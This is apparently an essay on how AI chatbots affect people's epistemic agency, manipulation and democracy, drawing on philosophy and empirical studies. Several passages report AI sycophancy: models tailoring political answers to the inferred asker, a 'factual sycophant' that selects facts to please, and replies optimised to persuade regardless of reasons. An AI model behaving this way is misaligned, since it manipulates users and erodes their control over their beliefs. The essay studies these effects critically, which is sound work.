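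There is less evidence that people lose skills they already had. Shaw and Nave cite research in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI during endoscopies became worse at diagnosis without it, but Liu and colleagues include that work in a body of evidence they call largely correlational. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, point out that people have always used tools for memory and calculation, often reorganising their thinking without weakening it. They worry that AI also takes over evaluation, including keeping track of where a claim came from. None of the experiments above tested whether months of relying on a chatbot make people worse at judging evidence or sources, which are more important skills for epistemic agency than working with fractions.

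### Accurate answers that nobody evaluates

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues that people lose something by not judging a claim themselves, even when the chatbot is right. A search engine returns documents for people to compare, while a chatbot returns one answer that hides disagreements among its sources. People then judge the answer partly by how fluent and confident it sounds. This often works with human speakers, because fluency tends to go with competence, but a language model can be just as fluent when it is wrong. The paper calls the result "Epistemia", in which plausible language replaces evaluation and people feel that they know something without having judged it.

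They argue that this problem remains even when the AI is accurate: "Judgment is not exercised; it is consumed." The puzzle experiments help show why. Someone who accepted a right answer without checking it would probably have accepted a wrong one delivered in the same tone, so her belief was accurate only because the chatbot happened to be. Such a person may hold more true beliefs than before but have less control over them.

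Quattrociocchi and colleagues distinguish Epistemia from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated recommendations too much. They argue that calling trust in a system excessive assumes the system could deserve trust, and that a language model could not because it has no internal means of forming or testing beliefs. But a system can deserve trust without having beliefs. People are right to rely on a thermometer, for example, because its readings track the temperature. The claim about language models is also doubtful. Tang and colleagues found models that abandoned the correct position in their replies but kept it in their written reasoning, which is hard to explain if nothing in the system separates truth from plausible wording. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' argument about what happens to users is stronger, since it has better evidence and does not depend on either claim.

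### The case for depending on others

Patients rarely evaluate a diagnosis, and most people's knowledge of science, history and current events comes from sources they have never checked. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that such dependence is often rational. Few people who believe that smoking causes cancer have examined the evidence, and many could not assess it if they did. Experts also depend on one another. Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. If knowing something required a person to evaluate all the evidence for it, even the people who ran that experiment would not know what it found.

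Hardwig concluded that someone can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think someone else has it. A layperson who insists on judging a medical question for herself may therefore be less rational than one who defers.

Shaw and Nave agree that deferring to a more reliable system can be the best policy, and their figures allow a rough calculation of when. In the first experiment, people rejected 7.3% of the chatbot's right answers and 20.2% of its wrong ones. At those rates, if the chatbot had been right 90% of the time, they would have rejected six or seven right answers and only two wrong ones out of every 100. Once the chatbot was right more than about 73% of the time, they would have done better to accept everything, even if they had corrected every wrong answer they caught. Checking a chatbot's answers improves accuracy only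 when people are good enough at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Hardwig's argument therefore counters the claim that skipping evaluation is always a loss, but it applies only when people have a good reason, beyond fluency, to think the source is reliable.

### When is it responsible to defer to AI?

A good track record is one such reason, but people have to be able to see it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five questions with an AI that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, though two of the four experiments compared only two of these records. When the researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation, people came to trust the consistently right AI 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently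 wrong AI persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the consistently right one. People tended to trust the AI from the start and to lower their trust only when they saw it fail.

An AI's track record also has to cover the same kind of question to be a good reason for trusting its answer. A chatbot's success with tax rules is little evidence that it will give good advice on a family quarrel, where it is more likely to validate whoever is asking. A good average can also mislead people about a particular answer. In one conversation in Jones and colleagues' study, an AI that had been right four times in a row talked a participant out of a correct answer.

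A check is useful only if it is likely to make different mistakes from the source it checks. A second doctor can examine the patient again and order another test. Asking the same chatbot to confirm its answer adds much less, and a different chatbot trained on much the same text may make the same mistake.

Someone must also be able to notice when the source fails, though it need not be the person relying on it. Patients often can't recognise a misdiagnosis, but colleagues, medical boards and courts sometimes can. Someone who consults a chatbot in private has little of this protection, so more depends on her own ability to catch errors. If the effect Liu and colleagues found in a short session also builds up over months, people who hand over most of their thinking would get less practice at the skills they need to catch those errors.

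The voter can more easily justify deferring to a chatbot on some parts of the rent control question than on others. Economists can check its summary of the research on whether rent control reduces the building of new homes, which is a factual matter. But whether to put today's tenants ahead of people who will need a flat in ten years is partly a question of values. No one can later show her the right answer to that, so she cannot learn whether the chatbot is usually right about such questions.

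## When does steering someone's beliefs wrong them?

Unlike a voter who asks a chatbot which side is right about rent control, people who wrote with a secretly biased assistant didn't choose to ask for its opinion, and few of them noticed the bias. That may not be enough to show that such steering wrongs people, because people influence one another's beliefs all the time without asking permission, and much of that influence is harmless or welcome.

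Philosophers have mostly approached the problem through manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from that of when and why manipulation is wrong. Manipulation is usually contrasted with rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and with coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable alternative. Guilt trips, nagging, flattery and making someone doubt her own judgement all seem to fall between the two, but they have so little in common that no definition fits them all well.

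### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. Unlike someone robbed at gunpoint, who knows why he is handing over his wallet, a manipulated person doesn't fully understand why she acted as she did.

They illustrate this with a martini lover who ought not to drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her, they tempt her openly, so they don't manipulate her. In a second case, other friends hear that she plans to spend the evening drinking. They know she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she stays sober. The articles are accurate and she agrees that she is better off, but on this account her friends have manipulated her, because she didn't know that they had influenced her decision.

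An influence can be open even if people don't know the psychology behind it. For example, smokers understand roughly why there are gruesome pictures on cigarette packs. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to put them there, because smokers reasonably assume otherwise. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as a bias in reasoning, and often target a particular person. *Online Manipulation* treats these only as the usual methods, but a companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), includes exploiting weaknesses in its definition of manipulation.

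Klenk (2021) objects in *(Online) manipulation* that some manipulation is not hidden. In an example he takes from Anne Barnhill, Janice plans a holiday in New York and her father keeps telling her, "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels. In another example, Zaire, an expert in online advertising who has no plans for children, sees more and more ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but still begins to doubt her decision.

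Susser and colleagues respond to cases like Janice's by arguing that a person who knows about the influence either can't resist it, which makes it coercive, or can resist it and gives in for bad reasons. They assume people can weigh an influence like any other consideration once they know about it. The experiments with biased autocomplete are evidence against this, since warning people beforehand did not reduce the shift in their opinions.

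Klenk also points out an odd consequence of the definition. If a car buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to his pride, the salesman hasn't manipulated him, so whether manipulation occurs depends on how alert or lucky the buyer is. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this, because they mostly assess "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The salesman's trick could be such a practice even when it fails. Zaire's case is harder for them, because she understands the influence and it works anyway.

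### Influence that bypasses reason

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes manipulation as influence that, at least in typical cases, bypasses people's rational capabilities. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as well as people imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this definition covers very little if taken literally. Even a guilt trip doesn't bypass reason entirely, because it works partly through what its target thinks about her parents. But a definition that included every non-rational influence would cover too much, including dressing up for a job interview.

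Massimo Renzo avoids both problems by proposing that a manipulator uses a person's reasoning instead of going around it, intentionally interfering with her efforts to respond to her reasons. In Robert Noggle's related account, a person can go wrong by holding a false belief, feeling an emotion that does not suit the situation, or attending too much to something that matters little. Attention is especially relevant to AI because a source can distort it using only true statements. It is difficult, however, to say which reasons count. Someone who believes that aircraft spray mind-controlling chemicals has good reason to go outdoors, but his belief also seems to give him reason to stay inside.

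### Influence by someone who doesn't care

Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Someone manipulates another person if he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons there may be for doing so. He disregards this if he would have chosen the method even if it had revealed no such reasons. Janice's father therefore manipulates her if he would have used guilt whether or not it gave her any information about New York.

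Klenk's definition of manipulation also covers a lot of advertising, selling and parenting of small children. He accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, and he suspects that parents' careless influence is often permissible. He can therefore keep the definition, but he leaves open which careless influence wrongs people.

### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Philosophers developed these accounts mainly with human manipulators in mind. For Susser and colleagues, influence is manipulative only if someone intends it to be hidden. They argue that people expect some causes of their decisions to escape their notice but don't expect deliberate meddling. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that Noggle's early account, which defines manipulation by intention, misses cases in which an AI system itself seems to be the manipulator. The same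 objection applies to Susser and colleagues' account and to Renzo's.

A simple bypassing account doesn't require intent, because it depends on what happens in the person influenced. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes a pop-up message, "keep working out to make sure you're date ready", that keeps a user exercising until she injures herself. The message could bypass her judgement whether or not the developers intended it to.

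On Klenk's account, manipulation requires someone or something with an aim. In 2021 he suggested that machines might be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because most could not grasp causality, let alone what makes one thing a reason for another. That argument is much weaker now that chatbots can explain and criticise reasons in detail. His test is still useful, though, because it can apply to the process that selects a reply. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model picked the draft most likely to change the reader's mind, even if it revealed no reasons.

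A system with no intentions can reduce someone's control over her beliefs. If it is not a moral agent, it can't wrong her, but the people who build and run it can. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that a system may manipulate people as a side effect of modelling how they behave. A company can fairly call such an effect unintended at first, but once it has good evidence of the effect, leaving the system unchanged is a decision.

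### Four cases

The accounts agree about some AI systems and disagree about others.

| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate chatbot that openly argues against a conspiracy theory | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation only if its makers would have used whatever worked |
| A chatbot that makes more claims than anyone could check | Manipulation if it hides its aim | Depends on whether the content or the number of claims persuades | Manipulation |
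| A factual sycophant | Not manipulation unless someone intends to hide the slant | Not literally, though it distorts attention | Manipulation, at least of the user's approval |
| A feed that no one designed to persuade | Not manipulation | Depends on whether people weigh the posts | Manipulation, at least of the user's engagement |

Even the debunking chatbot, which looks the most innocent, can wrong someone by leaving out relevant facts. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would count against her pro-choice position. She thinks he would be mistaken to do so, so she doesn't mention them. Everything she tells him is true, and she sincerely believes her conclusion. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and thinks it wrongs Bob, who wants to judge by all the evidence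 he would find relevant and has no compelling reason to expect her to hide any.

A debunking chatbot would do something similar if it didn't mention that regulators once withdrew a vaccine over a rare side effect, because the user might give it too much weight. The user's new belief would be true, but he might abandon it if he discovered the omission. Breakey makes an exception for people who have time for only their best points, and for open advocates such as defence lawyers, whose listeners know to look elsewhere for the other side. A chatbot is seldom short of time, but it can tell the user at the start that it will argue for one side.

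The bypassing account's verdict on the chatbot that overwhelms people with claims depends on whether people respond to the content of the claims or only to their number, which the experiments have not settled. The answer doesn't affect the verdict on Klenk's account, under which a campaign that told a chatbot to make many claims simply because that persuades people has influenced them carelessly, even if some of them weighed every claim.

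The factual sycophant is the hardest case. Its user responds to each true fact in the right direction, so nothing literally bypasses her reason, and usually nobody intends to deceive her. It also falls outside Breakey's definition, because it is not defending a conclusion of its own. Still, its way of selecting facts is hardly more defensible than Anna's. She at least selects facts to lead Bob to what she thinks is the truth, while the sycophant's selection depends only on what the user has just said.

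Klenk's account covers sycophantic AI and feeds, but only indirectly. If these systems aim at anything, they aim at approval or engagement, and the change in belief is a by-product. On his definition, a feed might manipulate someone into scrolling without manipulating her into the political views she picks up from it. If those views are what matters, manipulation may be the wrong thing to look for.

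### The argument from lost control

Another argument avoids these disputes because it requires neither a manipulator nor a definition of manipulation:

1. AI systems shape which reasons people meet.
2. People cannot see or contest the selection.
3. Control over a belief requires being able to see and contest the selection of one's reasons.
4. Therefore AI systems reduce people's control over their beliefs.

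One objection to blaming AI systems for shaping which reasons people encounter is that parents, teachers and friends do so too. Susser and colleagues accept this, and follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in describing an autonomous person as only part author of her life. Cass Sunstein, one of the inventors of the nudge, makes a similar point about presenting choices. A surgeon has to mention either a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate first, and patients are more likely to choose the operation if they hear about survival. Since some framing is inevitable, Sunstein thinks it is pointless to object to framing in general.

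Some influence is inevitable, but that doesn't justify every deliberate use of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into one another, but a man on his way to a job interview still isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, also doubts that deliberate arrangement is inevitable, since every old city has a layout but many had no planner. He fears that AI could apply nudging to so many choices that it becomes a kind of "autocomplete for life". He also cites research that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results. That supports his claim that framing effects are not everywhere, but it also gives less reason to fear them.

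People can sometimes uncover a chatbot's or feed's selection, but they usually have no particular reason to try. The claim that they cannot see or contest it is therefore too strong. Newspaper readers don't see the stories an editor rejected either, and a chatbot user, unlike them, can ask the source for the best case against what it has just told her. But most readers know roughly where a newspaper stands, and because it prints the same articles for everyone, critics and rivals can point out what it omits. A private conversation has no other readers who could do this.

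The claim about what control requires is the most doubtful. People can't inspect how everything they learned at school was selected, and the case for depending on experts suggests that they often don't need to. Neil Levy, a philosopher who defends many nudges, argues that a nudge can itself give someone a reason. A patient told that 90% of people survive an operation may sensibly take the surgeon's wording as a recommendation. If so, he is responding to evidence about what the surgeon thinks, even though she has nudged him.

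Levy's argument works when the person who arranged the information was trying to get things right. The surgeon's wording is evidence because she knows about the operation and presumably wants her patient to live. A post at the top of a feed also looks like a recommendation, but feeds rank posts by predicted engagement. The post's position therefore isn't a reason to think it is important or true, even if a reader takes it as one.

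A weaker requirement survives these objections. A person has less control over a belief if the selection of her reasons could be badly skewed and she would have no reasonable chance to find out and correct for it. The argument then applies well to the naive user of a factual sycophant, because every fact she checks turns out to be true. It applies much less to someone debating a chatbot that has announced which side it is on. Whether AI reduces a person's control also depends on what she would have used instead. Someone whose only source was a partisan radio station may gain control over her beliefs by using a slanted chatbot, because it answers her questions.

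### Is it right to restrict inquiry for the sake of accuracy?

Some philosophers defend epistemic paternalism, the view that it can be right to interfere with people's inquiry, without consulting them, so that they end up with more accurate beliefs. Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in 1991. A standard example is that judges often keep a defendant's past misconduct from jurors, who might give it too much weight. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended the view in a 2013 book, arguing that people are both biased and overconfident, so they can't be relied on to correct themselves. The puzzle experiments give this some support, because people would have done better to accept every answer from a fairly reliable chatbot than to judge for themselves.

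Breakey replies that people who restrict information are just as prone to bias and overconfidence. Anna is sure the facts she hides from Bob are misleading, but by hiding them she also loses the chance to learn from him that she is wrong.

The two sides also disagree about whether such interference threatens autonomy. Ahlstrom-Vij cites Raz's view that paternalism does not interfere with autonomy in matters that everyone values only as a means to something else. Scientists testing a drug, for example, want to know whether it is safe and don't much mind which rules they follow to find out. Breakey answers that interference threatens autonomy if the person affected values thinking the matter through for herself, as many people plainly do. He still accepts restrictions on jurors and drug researchers, because they know the rules and could be expected to agree to them.

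Openness therefore makes a practical difference when a chatbot is paternalistic. If it refuses to argue for a conspiracy theory, as GPT-5.2 often did in Costello and colleagues' experiment, the user can see the refusal and look elsewhere. If it discusses the theory but leaves out whatever might encourage him, without telling him, he has no reason to look elsewhere. Either policy might make his beliefs more accurate, but the refusal lets him decide whether to keep looking.

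The case for valuing agency for its own sake, even when manipulation leads someone to the truth, rests on examples in which manipulation does someone good and still seems regrettable. In one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He may well be justified, but it would have been better to find an honest way to help her. Someone who cares only about results could explain the regret as a sensible fear of manipulators, who are often selfish or mistaken. That explanation is less convincing here because the example stipulates that Irving is neither.

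Examples like this support treating the loss of agency as a real harm that other considerations can outweigh. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences, since an interrogator might have to use it to find a hidden bomb. In the case where Claire is content with her racism until a chatbot flatters her out of it, the chatbot's makers have a serious excuse, because the change protects people she would otherwise have mistreated. But that excuse holds only if they had no honest alternative, and the debunking experiments suggest that accurate evidence often works.

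### How far is Claire responsible?

In Coeckelbergh's original case, Claire wants to give up her racist belief. She didn't choose to grow up with it, and AI now makes it harder to abandon. Coeckelbergh doubts that people can be responsible for beliefs that they did not form voluntarily and that were subject to influences beyond their control. But he also thinks that Claire is still free to change her mind. Together, these points suggest that she is hardly to blame for acquiring the belief but has some responsibility for whether she keeps it.

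How much effort a person should put into checking a belief depends partly on how it affects other people. The inconvenience of a few searches would excuse her for not checking the age of a scotch, but it is a poor excuse for not checking a belief that affects whom she hires or trusts. She can also control her conduct more directly than her beliefs. Even while a belief lingers, she can refuse to rely on it when deciding how to treat someone, so she is responsible for her conduct sooner than for the belief.

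Claire would have a stronger defence if she had never met evidence against her belief and had no reason to suspect that her feed was leaving it out. Breakey makes this point about Bob, who could have searched for the facts Anna hid but "doesn't know what he doesn't know". Claire already knows that science doesn't support her belief, so she can't fully use this defence. A propagandist who targets her is also to blame, but his guilt doesn't cancel hers, just as a thief is no less guilty because a friend encouraged him.

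Coeckelbergh suggests that Claire might find it easier to drop her belief in white superiority if she let her moral conviction that racism is wrong influence her thinking. This risks confusing a reason to wish she didn't hold the belief with evidence that it is false. The harm a belief does to people isn't by itself evidence against it, but it is a strong reason for her to check the evidence again and to distrust a source that keeps telling her what she grew up hearing.

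### What changing her mind does to Claire

Revising this belief may also change how Claire understands herself. Coeckelbergh draws on the idea of narrative identity, the story a person tells about who she is and how she became that way. Besides giving up the false belief, Claire wants to be the kind of person who doesn't believe such things, and to have a story in which the belief no longer plays a part.

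That makes the belief harder to drop, because other beliefs depend on it. If her success doesn't show that white people are superior, she may have to explain that success differently, perhaps by the advantages she had. She may also have to think less of the people who raised her. Coeckelbergh doesn't expect her to question everything at once. She can keep other beliefs that she regards as part of herself, and deciding to keep one after reflection can also be an exercise of epistemic agency.

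He asks whether she would still be the same person afterwards, and leaves the question open. In one sense she clearly would be, since she would remember her childhood and still owe an apology to anyone she had mistreated. But her story would change, and AI could interfere with that too. A chatbot that saves her old opinions and gives replies that agree with them might keep drawing her back to the person she is trying to stop being.

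It could also help her tell a story that isn't true. In the choice-blindness experiments, people explained choices they hadn't made just as fluently as ones they had. If a chatbot had flattered Claire out of her racism, she might sincerely remember reasoning her way out of it.

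## What does steering mean for democracy and for power over knowledge?

Claire's beliefs also affect other people, because she votes. Coeckelbergh had already used her case in *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* (2022), where he argues that citizens share power by acting on their political beliefs, so whoever controls those beliefs takes over some of that power. Someone brainwashed by an authoritarian regime can still vote, but her vote reflects the regime's wishes rather than her own.

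### What democracy asks of its citizens

How much epistemic agency citizens need depends on the kind of democracy. On what Coeckelbergh calls a thin conception, citizens choose representatives every few years, so they need to know roughly what the candidates propose and hear more than one political voice, or they have nothing to choose between. On a thick conception, they also take part in public deliberation, where they have to give reasons, listen to people who disagree and change their minds when they hear a better argument.

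Belief offloading therefore threatens thick democracy more than thin democracy. A voter who accepts a reliable chatbot's verdict on rent control can cast a sensible vote. But if a tenant at a public meeting offers evidence against that verdict, the voter can't judge how much weight to give it, because she doesn't know what her own belief is based on.

Coeckelbergh also fears that convincing fakes will make citizens doubt their own ability to tell truth from falsehood. Citizens may then hand political judgement to experts and to the companies that run the AI, which could lead to technocracy or even totalitarianism. This is the most speculative part of his argument. He concedes that deepfakes had had little political impact by the time he wrote. He also expects people to hand over their judgement because they doubt themselves, but in the puzzle experiments people handed theirs to a chatbot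 while becoming more confident.

He rightly qualifies much of the paper with the words "if and in so far", because he shows that losing control over political beliefs would damage democracy, but not that citizens are losing it. The feed experiments, for example, showed less narrowing than he feared.

### Speakers and listeners

Deliberation also requires that people get a fair hearing. In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes how prejudice wrongs people as knowers. Her best-known example comes from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury in Alabama refuses to believe Tom Robinson, a Black man falsely accused of rape, even though the evidence supports him.

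Kristie Dotson uses the term "epistemic oppression" for persistent and unwarranted barriers that stop people from using a community's shared means of making knowledge, and so from contributing to that knowledge. Suppose residents near a factory keep careful records of who falls ill, but year after year health officials accept only data from laboratories that the residents can't afford. The residents can't add to what the officials know, even though they may know more about the illness than anyone else.

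Tom Robinson and the residents can't get others to accept what they say, while Claire's problem is what she hears. Coeckelbergh openly extends both ideas to what he calls "knowledge consumption", and describes Claire as epistemically oppressed because she lacked access to scientific evidence and to moral ideas that might have countered her racism.

This stretches the concepts too far. Fricker set aside the unfair distribution of information and education as a different kind of problem. Claire also belongs to the group whose prejudice silences others, so she has more in common with the jurors than with Tom Robinson. Charles Mills's "white ignorance", which Coeckelbergh also mentions, suits her better. It is ignorance that racial domination produces and sustains. Claire does lose control over her beliefs, but epistemic agency already describes that loss.

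The original concepts apply more directly to AI when a system processes what people say. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. If a council used such a model to summarise a consultation, the model might give those people's views less weight because of how they write.

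### Many voters, one source

Badly informed voters can still decide well together if they make different mistakes. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument in 1785. Suppose 10,001 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each independently has a 52% chance of getting it right. The majority is then almost certain to be right, because most of the errors cancel out.

Now suppose half of them consult the same chatbot, which lowers their chance of being right from 52% to 47%. The majority of the whole group will then be right only about 16% of the time. If many different sources misled people just as much but in different directions, the average would stay near 52% and the majority would still almost always be right. But if the chatbot lowered its users' chance by only one point, which is roughly the effect of covert argument on a hypothetical vote (though that estimate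 is uncertain), the majority would still be right more than 99% of the time.

Few political questions have an answer this clear, but a shared source can also move a majority away from what its members would otherwise have preferred. A few companies set the chatbot defaults for very many users, and a single edit to Grok's hidden instructions changed its answers across X within hours. Coeckelbergh considers the hope that AI will instead spread knowledge and power more widely, but finds such tendencies hard to spot. He was writing in 2022 about companies such as Google and Facebook, but the chatbot market is about as concentrated.

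### Which way do current models lean?

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) measured how chatbots treat political issues when people ask for help with writing. It combined 212 issues with thousands of templates taken from real requests, and tested eight models in late 2024. Every model had a clear default stance on at least 70% of the issues, though the stance was often neutral. GPT-4o-mini consistently took a side on 111 of the issues. Some of these stances are welcome, since hardly anyone wants a chatbot to be neutral about domestic violence. But the models' leanings were very similar, so someone who switched from one of these chatbots to another would have found much the same slant. On a subset of 20 issues, all eight models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican voters.

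Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on issues in Sweden's election. Five of the models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

In the American midterms the gap looked much wider. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a test in which researchers ordered two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races, without hedging. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The order not to hedge also matters, because a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a near-unanimous result,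 and in the Swedish test GPT stood out for its neutral, balanced texts.

Asking a chatbot about its politics is unlikely to reveal its leanings. According to *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models' descriptions of their own politics are centrist, but their answers to individual questions put them on the libertarian left.

A model's slant also depends on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the 500 most partisan questions from a set of American opinion surveys. When the models had no information about the person asking, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the person claimed to be a progressive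 Democrat.

Törnberg and Schimmel then asked the models which answer the person asking the question wanted to hear. When given no identity for that person, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. When asked to describe the person, they nearly always guessed a researcher, pollster or academic. Some of the left-wing slant measured in earlier tests may therefore be sycophancy towards the tester.

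Conservatives who reveal their politics to a chatbot get more conservative answers, which makes a uniform push on the whole electorate less likely. But citizens who each hear their own side's view from the same chatbot may think that a neutral source has confirmed it, which makes them harder to persuade at a public meeting.

### Does AI make people more alike?

The evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike is stronger than the evidence that it does the same to their opinions. People who learned from AI summaries gave more similar advice than people who had searched the web. Padmakumar and He found in 2023 that essays written with a model trained on human feedback were more alike than essays people wrote alone.

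For opinions, one large experiment points slightly the other way. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, three-quarters about policy proposals and the rest about travel. Among those who discussed policy, the spread of opinions grew by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant. The six models, which included GPT-5 and Grok 4, did not differ significantly in how they changed people's views. Two models with different slants therefore won't necessarily affect opinions differently, at least when nobody has told them to persuade.

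However, one conversation can't reveal a process that takes years. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, worry that if most people rely on systems with overlapping training data and similar goals, they will start to frame problems and weigh evidence in the same ways. They cite an estimate that AI wrote at least part of about 9% of newly published American news articles. Such articles can become training data for later models.

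### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that a feedback loop between people and AI models could trap a whole population in false beliefs. Models learn from people, people learn from the models, and the next models learn from those people.

In their mathematical model, everyone is trying to estimate the same quantity and keeps making noisy measurements of it. An AI system combines everyone's current estimates and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already contains her own opinion, so she counts that opinion twice. The AI then learns from her overconfident estimate and passes it on to everyone else. The outcome depends on a single product:

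number of people × weight the AI gives each person × weight each person gives the AI

A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated certainty at face value, and a weight of 0.2 means counting it for a fifth as much. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the product is 4. Each pass through the loop multiplies the certainty attached to old opinions by four, while new measurements add only a fixed amount, so the earliest measurements, which may be badly wrong, outweigh all later ones. Qiu and colleagues prove that when the product is above 1, the group never settles on the truth. With both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the influence of repeated opinions fades and everyone eventually reaches the truth.

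The weights probably shrink as the number of people grows, so the product may be less alarming than it looks for a chatbot with a billion users. If an AI gave 1,000 people a weight of one-thousandth each, the product would equal the weight each person gives the AI. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. The model also assumes that nobody realises the AI is repeating the group's own opinions. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and abilities that AI systems acquire without learning from people, would work against lock-in.

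The researchers also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for the young. It also played an authority whom these people took for an expert but who only summarised what they believed. On all four topics, opinions started out varied and converged near one extreme. This shows that the loop can work outside the equations, but it is weak evidence about real people, because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence.

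Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from a public collection covering 167,062 users. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures showed less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

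The researchers call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version may attract different uses. The measure also tracks what people write about rather than what they believe, and two users who both ask about abortion may disagree completely. Lock-in is a coherent possibility, but so far there is little direct evidence for it.

### Finding common ground

AI can also mediate between people who disagree. In the main experiment, reported in 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a system they named the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist of public deliberation. Up to five people each wrote their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a reward model predicted how each person would rank them. A voting rule then picked the winners from these predictions.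 The participants voted on the winning statements and criticised the favourite, and the system revised it for a second vote.

The Habermas Machine's method resembles the one Hackenburg and colleagues used to make chatbots more persuasive, but it searches for a statement that everyone in the group would endorse rather than the reply most likely to persuade one person.

According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), 5,734 people in the UK took part in the research. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, a modest lead. More importantly for democracy, groups were less divided after the process. Tessler and colleagues found that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave minority views somewhat more weight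 than their share.

The designers deliberately left aside the quality of people's facts, so these results don't show that the groups moved closer to the truth. The participants never spoke to one another. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an objection by Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never held that discussion should be steered towards agreement. Some citizens may refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

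Whoever runs such a system also chooses how to combine opinions. Suppose four people would rate statement A at 9 out of 10 and a fifth would rate it at 1, while all five would rate statement B at 7. Adding up the ratings favours A, 37 to 35, but a rule that protects the least satisfied person favours B. Neither rule is neutral, and participants who see only the winning statement can't tell which one the organisers used. *Agora* (2026) cites a related worry that using AI to summarise public input gives too much "interpretive power" to whoever controls the summary.

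Hewitt and colleagues tested whether ordinary chatbots could have some of the same benefits. They compared their results with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, questions experts and talks in small groups. On the same 65 proposals, people's average opinion tended to shift in the same direction after they talked to a chatbot as it had in the polls. People who had chatted about travel showed no such pattern. The polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on the 10-point scale, but the chatbots did not.

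The chatbots probably supplied some of the same considerations as the briefings and experts, but nobody had to face an opponent. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that sycophancy also contributed, though they didn't test this.

### Expertise for people who had little

Coeckelbergh points out that well-educated people already have more power over their own beliefs than others. AI might narrow that gap. Marchal and colleagues imagine it helping a layperson talk to a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser by explaining jargon, checking the advice for conflicts of interest and suggesting questions to ask. The layperson would still depend on the expert, but would have more say over the inquiry.

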